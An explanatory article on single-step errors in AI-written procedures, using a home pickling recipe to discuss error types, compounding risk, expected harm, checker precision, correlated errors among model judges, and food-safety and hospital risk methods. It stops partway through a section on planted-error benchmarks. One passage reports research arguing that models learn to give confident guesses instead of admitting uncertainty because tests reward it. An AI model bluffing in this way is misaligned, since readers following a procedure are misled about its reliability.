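# Single-step errors in AI-generated procedures and how to check each step

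## What a single-step error is and why it is easy to miss

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write procedures, including recipes, laboratory protocols, medication schedules and commands for installing software. A procedure is an ordered list of steps meant to reach a stated goal with stated materials. A single-step error is a fault in one step of an otherwise correct procedure. The step may have the wrong substance or the wrong parameter (a value such as a dose, a temperature or a version number), or it may be missing or out of order. One such fault can spoil the result or injure the person following the procedure.

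Pickling cucumbers in vinegar is a good example because the method is short and food scientists have documented what goes wrong when cooks change it. The goal is crisp pickles that keep in a cupboard. The eight steps are a simplified illustration, not a tested recipe.

1. Wash 1 kg of small cucumbers and cut a thin slice off the blossom end of each.
2. Pack the cucumbers into four clean, hot half-litre jars.
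3. Pour 500 ml of vinegar (5% acidity) and 500 ml of water into a pan.
4. Stir in 30 g of pickling salt.
5. Bring the brine to a boil.
6. Fill each jar with hot brine to about 1 cm below the rim.
7. Close the jars and keep them in boiling water for 10 minutes.
8. Let the jars cool, then store them for three weeks before opening.

### The kinds of error

If step 3 calls for 4% vinegar, the recipe has a wrong value. Food-safety specialists warn in Virginia Tech's *Be wary of low-acidity vinegar options when preserving food at home* (2023) that vinegar below 5% can leave preserved food without enough acid to be safe. Acid keeps *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that causes botulism, from growing in the jar. The proportion of vinegar to water matters for the same reason. Halving the vinegar to 250 ml lowers the mixture's acidity from 2.5% to about 1.7%. Quick pickles should have at least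 as much vinegar as water, according to Pacific Northwest Extension advice reproduced on the website Healthy Canning, though this rule of thumb does not come from the US Department of Agriculture.

Homemade vinegar would be a wrong substance. A pickling guide from the University of Kentucky tells home canners not to use it because its acidity is unknown. Table salt in step 4 is also a wrong substance, but its anti-caking agents only cloud the brine. If the cook skips the trimming in step 1, the pickles may go soft, because cucumber blossoms contain softening enzymes. If steps 6 and 7 are swapped, the cook heats the closed jars and then opens them to add brine, which breaks the seal even though no action is missing.

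Two steps can contradict each other even though each looks fine on its own. If step 2 calls for eight jars instead of four, the brine made in step 3 won't fill them, and a cook who tops up the jars with water will dilute the vinegar. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how-to instructions written by models, gives a more obvious example in which the reader cuts a board into five equal pieces in one step and stacks them with the largest on top in a later one.

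A vague step counts as an error when it leaves the reader unable to act, as "Add enough vinegar" would here. Chang and colleagues examined a model-generated slow-cooker recipe for glazed nuts that called for keeping the nuts on low heat until the glaze thickened, but didn't specify the cooking time or whether the lid should be on.

Researchers classify these errors differently. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a system that turns written biology protocols into work for people and laboratory machines, uses four categories: a replaced parameter or reagent, a deleted critical step, an inconsistency between steps, and an ambiguous instruction. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models understand everyday procedures, separates missing, incorrect and misordered steps. Categories can overlap. One model-written guide in Chang and colleagues' collection,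 on selling a share of a jointly owned apartment, went from notifying the co-owners to signing the sale without the 30 days in which they may offer to buy. The sale is therefore premature, and the error could be classed as a missing step or a missing waiting time.

### Untrue, goal-defeating and harmful

People often confuse three questions: whether a step is true, whether the procedure still reaches its goal, and whether the error could hurt someone. An instruction is not true or false in the way a statement is, but it usually implies a claim, such as that 4% vinegar is strong enough for canning. The pickle example shows how much the answers to the three questions can differ.

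| Change to the recipe | Is it true? | Does it reach the goal? | Could it hurt someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 adds that the blossom end is poisonous | No | Yes | No |
| Step 1 omits the trimming | Nothing untrue | No, the pickles may be soft | No |
| Step 3 has 6% vinegar | Yes, it is strong enough | Yes | No |
| Step 3 has 4% vinegar | No, it is too weak | No, the jars may not keep safely | Yes |
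| Step 8 has the cook lift the jars from boiling water by hand | Nothing untrue | Yes | Yes |

A fact-checker would object to the false but harmless claim that the blossom is poisonous, and would miss the omitted trimming and the error that leads to a scalded hand. Someone who checked only for harm would miss the error that makes the pickles soft. When scoring procedures, Chang and colleagues look for a "critical failure", a fault bad enough to stop the goal being reached or to make the instructions unusable, even if it isn't dangerous.

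A lot also hangs on how someone has worded the goal. Suppose step 5 ends with the advice to add water if the brine tastes too sour. The water really does make it milder, and if the cook asked for mild, crisp pickles, the batch is a success on the day. If the cook asked for pickles that keep, it may be a failure, and a dangerous one. (The Kentucky guide recommends sugar instead, which leaves the acid alone.)

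The errors in the 4% and 6% rows are the same size, but Virginia Tech's specialists accept vinegar above 5% as a substitute, provided the cook doesn't use less of it. The size of a numerical error is therefore a poor guide to its danger unless one also knows where the safe limit is and which side of it the number falls on.

The harm from an error in one step can also depend on another step. In University of Maine Cooperative Extension's *News Flash*, the National Center for Home Food Preservation advises people who have already canned food with 4% vinegar to move the jars to the refrigerator if less than 24 hours have passed, and to throw the food away after that. The weak vinegar in step 3 is a hazard because the jars go into a cupboard in step 8.

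### Scripts and recipes

Chang and colleagues distinguish executable procedures, which can be run to find out whether they are correct, from descriptive ones, where the model can only describe the actions in words. An installation script is executable, while recipes and instructions for filing taxes or replacing a kitchen faucet are descriptive.

Two examples from Rahmani and colleagues show the difference. A model explaining how to find out how long a Linux computer has been running gave the command `uptime`, where the reference procedure, the version accepted as correct, had `uptime -p`. Anyone with a Linux machine can run the shorter command and see that it still gives the answer, but in a different format. The same model also explained how to turn all-purpose flour into cake flour, and told the cook to sift it repeatedly but left out the step of replacing some of it with cornstarch. Sifting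 doesn't change the flour's composition, so the procedure fails, but no computer will report an error, and a person has to know about the cornstarch or bake a cake to catch it.

Testing the pickle recipe would take three weeks, and one good batch would be only weak evidence that the recipe is safe. A jar with too little acid can look and taste normal, and many such jars never make anyone ill.

Researchers who cannot run a procedure usually compare it with a reference procedure, but references contain errors too. Rahmani and colleagues took their references from the how-to site wikiHow and used a model to clean them up. Three annotators checked each of 200 references, and at least two of the three judged the reference correct in 81.5% of cases.

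An execution check, in which someone or something carries out the procedure, also has limits because it catches only the faults that show up in whatever the tester measures. A backup script can finish without an error after copying the wrong folder. Li and colleagues raise the same worry about laboratory robots, where a faulty protocol can become valid code that carries out an invalid experiment. A robot will incubate cells at 4°C instead of 37°C if its code specifies that temperature.

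### Why fluent text hides a wrong number

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and choosing among the likely ones. "Cook with the lid off for 2 hours" and "cook with the lid off for 4 hours" have the same grammar, tone and layout, so a reader who doesn't already know the right time can't tell from the text which one is correct.

The standard training loss, cross-entropy, does not account for the size of a numerical mistake. It rewards only an exact match, as Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*. If the right digit is 5 and the model gives it a probability of 60%, the loss is −ln 0.6, about 0.51, whether the other 40% goes to 4 or to 9. Zuo and colleagues add a penalty based on numerical distance, which improved accuracy in fairly small open models on tasks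 such as arithmetic and reading clocks. The penalty would not by itself teach a model that 4% vinegar is dangerous and 6% is fine, since both are one away from 5.

Why do models that hardly ever misspell a word get facts wrong at all? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, answer by comparing writing with an easier task, that of judging whether a given text is valid. They prove a lower bound on the share of errors a model generates after its first stage of training, when it learns from a large body of text:

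err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv is the model's error rate on the "is it valid?" task, |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous texts, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The last two terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated. Birthdays, for example, have 364 wrong dates for each right one and no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Spelling is different because its patterns recur throughout the training data.

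The numbers in procedures probably fall between the two. Vinegar with 5% acidity is standard in canning advice, but the boiling time for an unusual relish may appear on only one web page. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't stop models from guessing, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better on average by giving a definite number.

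A model can also give the common answer when the prompt includes a fact that makes it wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because that is the usual answer for short distances, but the user needs the car at the car wash. On 500 everyday questions of this type, without web search, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues wrote the questions to invite the common but wrong answer, so these are not error rates for ordinary requests. A model would make the same error in a pickling procedure if it gave the standard recipe to a cook who had mentioned having only 4% vinegar.

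Neat presentation is not evidence that a procedure is correct. Chang and colleagues tracked several models during training and found that formatting faults, such as repeated steps, fell early and then levelled off, while the validity of the procedures kept improving. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) became worse at recognising errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. In Chang and colleagues' early trials, many annotators either marked every departure from the reference as critical or overlooked indisputable failures "masked by coherent surface form".

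### How often people ask for instructions

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on demand for how-to advice. The study used an automated classifier to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80%. Co-author David Deming wrote in the newsletter forklightning that practical guidance alone accounted for 28.3% of messages, but that category includes tutoring, fitness advice and creative ideas as well as how-to advice. Chang and colleagues cite the study's narrower figure for how-to advice, about 8.5%.

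Deming also puts tutoring at 10.2% of messages, or more than 260 million a day. That implies roughly 2.5 billion messages a day in total, and a little over 200 million a day for how-to advice in 2025. The how-to figure is only a rough guide to the number of procedures, because it leaves out recipes, which the classifier put under information seeking, and includes requests that don't call for ordered steps.

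Use has grown since. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users above 1 billion and still lists practical guidance among the leading uses. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the company's published data cover individual accounts but not business accounts or its coding tool Codex, so they probably understate technical use, which would include most requests for install scripts.

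### Recall, precision and false positive rate

With that many requests, no expert can read every answer, so much of the research concerns checks that flag suspicious steps. Three numbers describe how good such a check is. Recall is the share of wrong steps that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of correct steps that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong.

If ten versions of the eight-step pickling recipe each have one wrong step, 10 of the 80 steps are wrong and 70 are right. If a check flags 8 of the wrong steps and 7 of the right ones, its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%, its false positive rate is 7 out of 70, or 10%, and its precision is 8 out of 15, or 53%.

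Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If only ten of 100 versions of the recipe contain a wrong step, the same check still flags 8 of the 10 wrong steps, but it also flags 79 of the 790 right ones, and precision falls to 9%. The cook who follows up every warning would find about ten false alarms for each real error and would still miss the error in two of the ten faulty recipes.

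## How step errors add up and which steps deserve a check

A procedure is free of single-step errors only if every step is right, so its chances get worse as it gets longer. Let pᵢ be the probability that step i is wrong. If the errors are independent, meaning that a fault in one step makes a fault in another neither more nor less likely, the chances of being right multiply:

P(no wrong step) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

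If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, a 20-step procedure has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of being free of errors, so nearly one procedure in five has a wrong step. At 99.9% per step, the chance of an error-free procedure rises to 98%. To get 20-step procedures right 99% of the time, the model would need to get 99.95% of steps right.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the number of steps, H, that a model with step accuracy p can complete with success probability s: H = ln s / ln p. At 99% step accuracy, a model has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. Small gains in step accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks feasible, even if they barely change scores on a short test.

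In real procedures, some steps are riskier than others, because models are more accurate on common values than rare ones. If 19 steps are right 99.9% of the time and one is right only 80% of the time, the whole procedure is right about 78% of the time. Looking up the weak step and correcting it if necessary raises that to 98%. If all 20 steps instead have a 1% error rate, looking up one of them raises the procedure's chance of being right only from 82% to 83%.

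### When errors come together, or later steps repair them

The independence assumption is often wrong. A model that confuses pounds with kilograms while scaling up a recipe will get the cucumbers, the salt and the vinegar wrong together. Whatever the pattern of dependence, the chance of at least one error can't be lower than the largest pᵢ or higher than the sum of all the pᵢ. For 20 steps at 1% each, those limits are 1% and 20%. The lower limit applies if the errors always occur together, and the upper one if no procedure ever has two. Independence gives 18%, close to the upper limit. When errors cluster, fewer procedures are faulty but the faulty ones contain more errors on average, so a reader who finds one mistake has good reason to distrust the other steps.

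Yann LeCun applied the same product to single tokens in 2023. If each token has an error probability e, a text of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is close to zero for a long text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that every token carries the same risk. It cites a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on context far back. In a recipe, grammar determines most of the words, and the risk is concentrated in a few quantities and names.

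Experiments on long tasks have had mixed results. According to *LEAD* (2026), accuracy on long puzzles drops quickly even when each step is simple. By contrast, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model work through MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a file into a short fingerprint, in 196 steps. A single wrong digit ruins the result, so under the simple formula, even a 50% chance of finishing would require 99.65% accuracy per step. The study made the arithmetic reliable by having the model do each basic operation several times and keeping the most common answer. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and finds that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong.

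If something later in the process corrects a share rᵢ of the errors in step i, the factor for that step becomes 1 − pᵢ(1 − rᵢ). With a 1% error rate per step and half the errors corrected, the 20-step procedure succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 82%. In most of the long-task experiments, models carried out the steps and saw the results. But a model that writes a recipe in one go gets no such feedback, so any correction has to come from the cook or the physical process. Ten minutes in boiling water (step 7 of the pickling recipe) will partly make up for jars that weren't quite clean in step 2, but nothing after step 3 makes up for weak vinegar.

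### Averages, worst steps and expected harm

A procedure with 19 correct steps out of 20 has an average step score of 95%, even if the wrong step could poison the reader. Two faulty pickling recipes show how much the scoring rule matters. Recipe A leaves the blossom ends on, uses table salt and has the cook open the jars after one week instead of three. Recipe B's only fault is the 4% vinegar. The harm scores below are invented, with 1 point for a disappointing pickle and 1,000 for a jar that could cause botulism.

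| Scoring rule | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are right | 5 of 8 (63%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Pass only if every step is right | Fail | Fail |
| Harm from the worst step | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total harm | 3 | 1,000 |

Averaging ranks the dangerous recipe higher. The pass-or-fail rule gives both recipes the same result, as would Chang and colleagues' "critical failure" rule if the goal were crisp pickles that keep. Scoring by the most harmful step correctly ranks the dangerous recipe lower, but it ignores the number of faults, so a recipe with one cosmetic fault would tie with a recipe that has six.

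Before anyone has checked the recipe, the faults are only probabilities. One can still score by the worst step by taking the largest pᵢ, but for 20 steps at 1% each this gives 1%, when the chance of an error somewhere is about 18%. For deciding what to check, a better measure is the expected harm, in which hᵢ is the harm done if step i is wrong:

Expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Suppose the trimming step has a 10% chance of being wrong and the vinegar step a 1% chance. Trimming contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and vinegar 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A cook with time for one check should read the vinegar label, even though the trimming step is ten times as likely to be wrong.

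The vinegar step has the higher expected harm as long as botulism is more than ten times as bad as soft pickles, so it hardly matters here that nobody knows the exact ratio. Unlike the error product, the sum of expected harms doesn't require the errors to be independent. It does assume that the harms themselves add up, which isn't always true. For example, if a second error had the jars stored in the refrigerator instead of the cupboard, the two errors together would do less harm than the weak vinegar alone.

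A check that catches a share r of the errors in step i saves r × pᵢ × hᵢ on average, so it is worth doing if that saving outweighs the time it takes and the false alarms it raises.

### What a flag is worth

False alarms are expensive when errors are rare. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, measured how well different models spot wrong steps in biology protocols. GPT-6-luna, a general model, had a recall of 57% and a false positive rate of 8.4%. BioPRM, a step verifier (a model that gives each step a score for being wrong), reached 70% and 1.6%. If b is the share of steps that are wrong, precision follows from Bayes' rule:

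precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

If 1 step in 100 is wrong and both models perform as well as they did in the test, the results for 10,000 steps would be as follows.

| | GPT-6-luna | BioPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps flagged, out of 100 | 57 | 70 |
| Right steps flagged, out of 9,900 | 832 | 158 |
| Share of flags that are right | 6% | 31% |
| Chance that an unflagged step is wrong | 0.47% | 0.31% |

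BioPRM's flags are five times as trustworthy as GPT-6-luna's, mostly because its false positive rate is lower and only partly because of its modest lead in recall. A flag multiplies the odds that a step is wrong by recall divided by the false positive rate, which is about 7 for GPT-6-luna and 44 for BioPRM. Before the check the odds are 1 to 99, so even a step that BioPRM flags is more likely right than wrong. In the test, 11.5% of the steps were wrong and 85% of BioPRM's flags were correct. Errors may be much rarer in ordinary use, and then a smaller share of its flags would be correct.

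False alarms add up over a procedure the same way errors do. If they are independent, GPT-6-luna would wrongly flag at least one step in 83% of flawless 20-step procedures, and BioPRM in 28%. People who see a warning on almost every procedure have little reason to read the warnings.

When a checker flags no steps, the procedure is more likely to be free of errors, but it may still contain some. A 20-step procedure has about an 82% chance of being free of errors if nobody has checked it, 91% if GPT-6-luna has checked it and flagged nothing, and 94% if BioPRM has checked it and flagged nothing.

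A flag with 6% precision can still be useful. On the vinegar step, checking the label takes ten seconds, which is worthwhile given a 6% chance of an error that could cause botulism. The cook could reasonably ignore the same flag on the trimming step.

### Why a second checker may add little

An obvious remedy for low recall is to ask a second model. If two checkers each catch 57% of wrong steps and their misses are independent, only 0.43 × 0.43, or 18%, get past both, and combined recall rises to 82%. A third checker would raise it to 92%. (The false alarms pile up as well. Two checkers with independent false positive rates of 8.4% would wrongly flag 16% of right steps between them.)

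Now suppose that 30% of the wrong steps are ones that no available model recognises as wrong. Each checker still has a recall of 57%, because it catches 81% of the other errors. A second checker raises combined recall to 68% and a third raises it to almost 70%, but adding more can't raise it above 70%. If the models have all learned from canning pages that never mention the strength of the vinegar, ten of them can approve a recipe with 4% vinegar.

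There is good evidence that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a four-option question, two models choosing among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, so agreement above that rate points to a common cause. Agreement was substantially higher among accurate models and among those that shared a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that corrects for accuracy, also found that models' errors become more alike as capability increases, and that harder questions explained little of this trend.

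The same pattern appears when models act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which eight of ten judges vote for the same answer, but three of the eight share a blind spot. If those three always vote together, the eight votes amount to at most six independent opinions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a more promising mix of language models and judges of a different type, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of the other judges. Passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. The study notes that some of those errors may be disagreements among the human raters. These experiments concern exam questions, preferences and grading, so I can only guess at the size of the effect for recipes or install scripts, but I see no reason to expect procedures to be exempt.

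Comparing the checkers' answers doesn't solve the problem either. Disagreement is a useful warning, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that are consistently wrong in the same way don't contradict each other.

The right check depends on the kind of error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* separates slips, which vary from one attempt to the next, from gaps in knowledge, which don't. Repetition and voting work well on slips, which is why they helped with the MD5 arithmetic. To catch an error caused by a gap in knowledge, the checker needs new information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge that accepted a faulty answer, then flagged it when shown the three source passages behind it. Checking the pickling recipe against a tested canning table would probably help more than asking another five models.

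### Critical control points in food

Industries in which one bad step can kill people worked out how to choose the steps to check long before there were language models. Food producers use hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. A standard account is NACMCF's *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), written by a committee that advises the US government on microbes in food. The method has seven principles:

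1. Analyse the hazards.
2. Determine the critical control points.
3. Set critical limits.
4. Monitor them.
5. Plan corrective actions.
6. Verify that the system works.
7. Keep records.

A hazard is something in the food, such as a microbe, a chemical or a piece of metal, that could well make people ill or injure them if nobody controls it. The team first lists everything that could go wrong at each step, then judges each hazard by its severity and likelihood. Quality faults, such as untrimmed cucumbers, don't count. A critical control point is a step where control is possible and is essential to prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. NACMCF gives adjusting a food's acidity to prevent toxin formation as a possible example, and step 3 of the pickling recipe does this.

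A critical limit is the highest or lowest safe value at that step. For step 3, the limits could be vinegar of at least 5% acidity and at least as much vinegar as water. Monitoring means reading the label and measuring both liquids. If the cook finds out afterwards that the vinegar was too weak, the corrective action is to follow the National Center for Home Food Preservation's advice on refrigerating or discarding the jars.

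Critical limits are useful for checking generated text because they set a minimum or maximum. A minimum acidity for vinegar rules out 4% and allows 6%, while a plain comparison with a reference procedure would flag both.

The limits can take different forms, however. In NACMCF's example of cooked beef patties, the team concludes that the meat needs the equivalent of 155°F (68°C) for 16 seconds. One factory measures the patties' internal temperature. Another instead sets limits for oven temperature, humidity, belt speed and the thickness and composition of the patties. A program that searched the second factory's instructions for an internal temperature would wrongly report a missing step.

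NACMCF also explains why the method relies so little on testing the finished food. Contamination is often rare, so an adequate sample would have to be very large. If 1 jar in 1,000 were dangerous, testing 60 would find a bad one only about 6% of the time. Dairies therefore rely on the time and temperature of pasteurisation instead of looking for surviving bacteria in the milk.

All of this depends on the list of hazards. NACMCF warns that if the team overlooks one, the plan will fail however well people follow it. The warning is quite relevant to the HACCP plans that chatbots now write.

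### Failure mode and effects analysis in hospitals

HACCP separates the critical steps from the rest, but a hospital with dozens of risky steps also needs to know which to fix first. Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, comes from engineering. A failure mode is a way in which a step can fail to do its job. When a nurse asks about a patient's allergies, for instance, the nurse may fail to record them or may record only some. The team gives each failure mode a score from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how likely it is) and for detectability, where 10 means hardest to detect. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number:

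RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

Severity 5, occurrence 3 and detectability 6 make 90. The team works on the highest numbers first.

The standard objection to multiplying the scores is that they are ordinal. They show order but not distance, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not twice as bad, and the product has no clear meaning. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) show the odd results in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. With severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give the same product, 192, as scores of 8, 3 and 8, despite the large difference in severity. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second. The thousand possible combinations yield only 120 different products.

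The product can also rank the wrong fault first. If weak vinegar scores 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 10 for detectability, its RPN is 100. Soft pickles, with scores of 3, 8 and 5, get 120 and rank higher despite being less severe. PTCOG (2026), an organisation for specialists in proton and other particle therapy, used risk priority numbers in a report on treatment checks but acknowledged this weakness, particularly for failures that are severe but rare.

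Defenders answer that the number was never meant to measure risk. According to *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018), it measures priority, so that a team with limited resources works on a 900 before a 30. That is fair at the extremes, because a 900 requires two scores of 10 and one of 9. It is much less convincing for the 100 and the 120 above, which are in the wrong order of priority.

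A better reply is to change the arithmetic. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) contrasts FMEA with a method from the car industry that adds ranks taken from logarithmic scales. If each extra point means a tenfold increase, adding the points for probability and harm is equivalent to multiplying the probability by the harm, as in the expected-harm formula. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the FMEA standard, also responded by adding other ways of calculating the RPN and a method that places failures on a criticality matrix (IEC 2018).

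The US Department of Veterans Affairs had already built its own version for hospitals, based partly on HACCP. *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues, 2002) reports that almost every failure in patient care scored 10 on the usual severity scale, because almost any of them could injure someone. The department's current guide, *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)* (VA National Center for Patient Safety, 2021), uses four levels of severity and four of probability. The team reads a hazard score from a grid, and a score of 8 or more calls for further analysis.

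According to the guide, this score replaces the RPN, but each score in the grid is still severity times probability. A catastrophic event expected once in 5 to 30 years scores 4, the same as a minor one that happens several times a year, and both fall below the threshold. The decision tree that follows makes up for this. A failure with a low score stays in the analysis if it is a single-point weakness, meaning that the failure of this one step would make the whole process fail or harm someone. The team drops it only if an effective control already exists or the fault is so obvious that someone will certainly notice it in time.

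DeRosier and colleagues illustrate these tests with gas cylinders. Relying on a cylinder's colour to identify the gas is a single-point weakness, because paint chips and lighting varies. Connectors that fit only the right gas are an effective control. A missing label is an obvious fault. By these tests, the vinegar step would stay in the analysis however rare the error, because one wrong number is enough, nothing later corrects it, and the jar looks normal.

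Calculating risk more accurately doesn't help with a failure that nobody has listed. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse what could go wrong in the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, and compared the results with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 9 were of kinds that neither team had thought of, and 7 of those were omitted doses, the most frequently reported failure. The numbers are small and hospitals don't report every incident, but people who go through a process step by step seem to think more readily of doing a step badly than of not doing it.

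### Guide words in the chemical industry

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, makes the omitted dose harder to overlook. The method began in process industries such as chemicals, and UK Ministry of Defence guidance also recommends it for reviewing procedures. In IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), a team divides a system into parts, which may be the steps of a procedure, and states what each part should do. The team then applies a fixed list of guide words to each property of the part, such as an amount or a temperature, to identify possible deviations, and asks what could cause each one and what would follow. For written instructions, *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* suggests going phrase by phrase, usually starting with the verb.

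Step 3 of the pickling recipe reads "Pour 500 ml of vinegar (5% acidity) and 500 ml of water into a pan." The seven basic guide words give the following deviations.

| Guide word | Possible deviation in step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No vinegar | Unsafe, as the brine has no acid |
| More | 1 litre of water | Unsafe, at about 1.7% acidity |
| Less | 4% vinegar | May be unsafe, at 2% acidity instead of 2.5% |
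| As well as | A spoonful of baking soda | May be unsafe, as the soda neutralises some acid |
| Part of | Vinegar without the water | Very sour, but safe |
| Reverse | None that makes sense | None |
| Other than | Homemade vinegar | May be unsafe, as its strength is unknown |

The empty row is normal because, as IEC notes, not every combination of guide word and property gives a credible deviation. IEC also lists "early", "late", "before" and "after" for timing and order, which would catch a recipe in which the jars are closed before they are filled. "More" also needs to be applied to each ingredient separately, since more water is dangerous but more vinegar is not.

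In a conventional HAZOP, reviewers assume that the instructions are right and consider what happens if someone or something departs from them. In a generated procedure, the instructions themselves may be wrong, but the guide words still work if one reads the middle column as a list of mistakes the model could have made. Nearly all the dangerous rows concern the strength and proportion of the vinegar, so those are the values to look up in a reliable source.

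The method can miss a step that the procedure leaves out. IEC says that the value of a study depends on a complete and accurate description of the system. Using the word "no", the team asks what happens if the cook skips the ten minutes in boiling water, but only if the recipe mentions them. If the model left out step 7, the team has no phrase to apply "no" to, and somebody has to know what a complete recipe contains.

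## Experiments with planted errors

To measure how well a model checks procedures, researchers need procedures whose faults they already know. The simplest way to get one is to change one thing in a correct procedure. With the pickling recipe, they could lower the vinegar's acidity in step 3 from 5% to 4%, show a model all eight steps and see whether it picks out step 3. They can score the answer without consulting an expert or making the pickles, so a test can cover thousands of procedures.

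The test also needs some procedures without planted errors. If every procedure has a wrong step, the results give the checker's recall but not its false positive rate, and a model that would flag a correct procedure is not penalized for it.

### Origins in mathematics

Much of the method comes from research on mathematical reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a model to judge solutions. Outcome supervision trains the model only on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on whether each step is right. People labelled 800,000 steps in model-written solutions, stopping at the first wrong step in each solution to keep the comparison simple. The team used the labels to train a process reward model, a step verifier that estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying those probabilities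 gives a score for the whole solution, just as multiplying step accuracies gave the chance of an error-free recipe. The team then generated many solutions to each test problem and kept the one with the highest score. The chosen solutions were right for 78.2% of the problems, a higher share than when an outcome-trained model or a majority vote made the choice.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from errors that models made on their own. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest mistake in 3,400 solutions, about a third of which had none. Three experts had to agree on each solution. If they couldn't, the team brought in up to two more, and it still discarded about 30% of the solutions. The score combines accuracy on faulty and sound solutions so that a model that flags everything, or nothing, gets zero.

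The test covers only the earliest mistake because it is hard to judge whether the steps after it are right. If a solution has x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows can be valid and still produce a wrong answer. This is less of a problem with procedures. Using weak vinegar in step 3 doesn't make boiling for ten minutes in step 7 a mistake, so researchers can mark each step of a recipe separately.

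Step verifiers of the time did poorly on problems harder than those they were trained on, and general models with a suitable prompt did better. Zheng and colleagues also found that some solutions with the right answer contained a wrong step, 3.5% of them on grade-school problems and 51.8% on the hardest set. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that every step was right, at least in difficult mathematics.

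Expert labels are slow and expensive to produce, but hard to replace. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that the best verifier on ProcessBench was trained with large-scale step-by-step supervision, and that a verifier trained on "pseudo-labels", which stand in for real annotations, did very badly. Planting an error avoids much of the expense because whoever changes the step knows which one is wrong.

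In biology, BioLP-bench (2024) was an early test of whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was still in use in 2026, when Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* listed it among the tests of experimental design in an assessment of biological risk, because a model that can troubleshoot protocols could also help people who shouldn't be running them. *BioProBench* (2025) includes error recognition and step ordering among its tasks. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 draws on 27,000 human-written protocols and has more than 550,000 task items. It reports that ten widely used models understood protocols well in general but did much worse on tasks that required quantitative precision or awareness of safety.

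### Finding a step that doesn't belong

StepBench, the test of everyday procedures by Rahmani and colleagues, appeared in October 2026. Its five tasks are based on 6,885 wikiHow procedures in 81 categories, with a median length of four steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two strong models and a small one. For the last two rows, a trained judge model, StepEval, decided whether the text had a critical failure.

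| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the last step from four options | 75.7 | 78.8 | 21.6 |
| Choose a missing step from four options | 73.6 | 78.2 | 26.3 |
| Find the replaced step | 66.5 | 71.1 | 48.0 |
| Put shuffled steps in order | 63.0 | 58.7 | 16.0 |
| Write the next step | 79.7 | 77.0 | 50.4 |
| Write the whole procedure (not one of the five tasks) | 92.1 | 84.5 | 53.6 |

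The third row is the planted-error test. A program replaces one step, picked at random, with a step from another procedure in the same category, choosing one that resembles the original procedure as a whole. The model must then give the number of the incorrect step. In a four-step procedure, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

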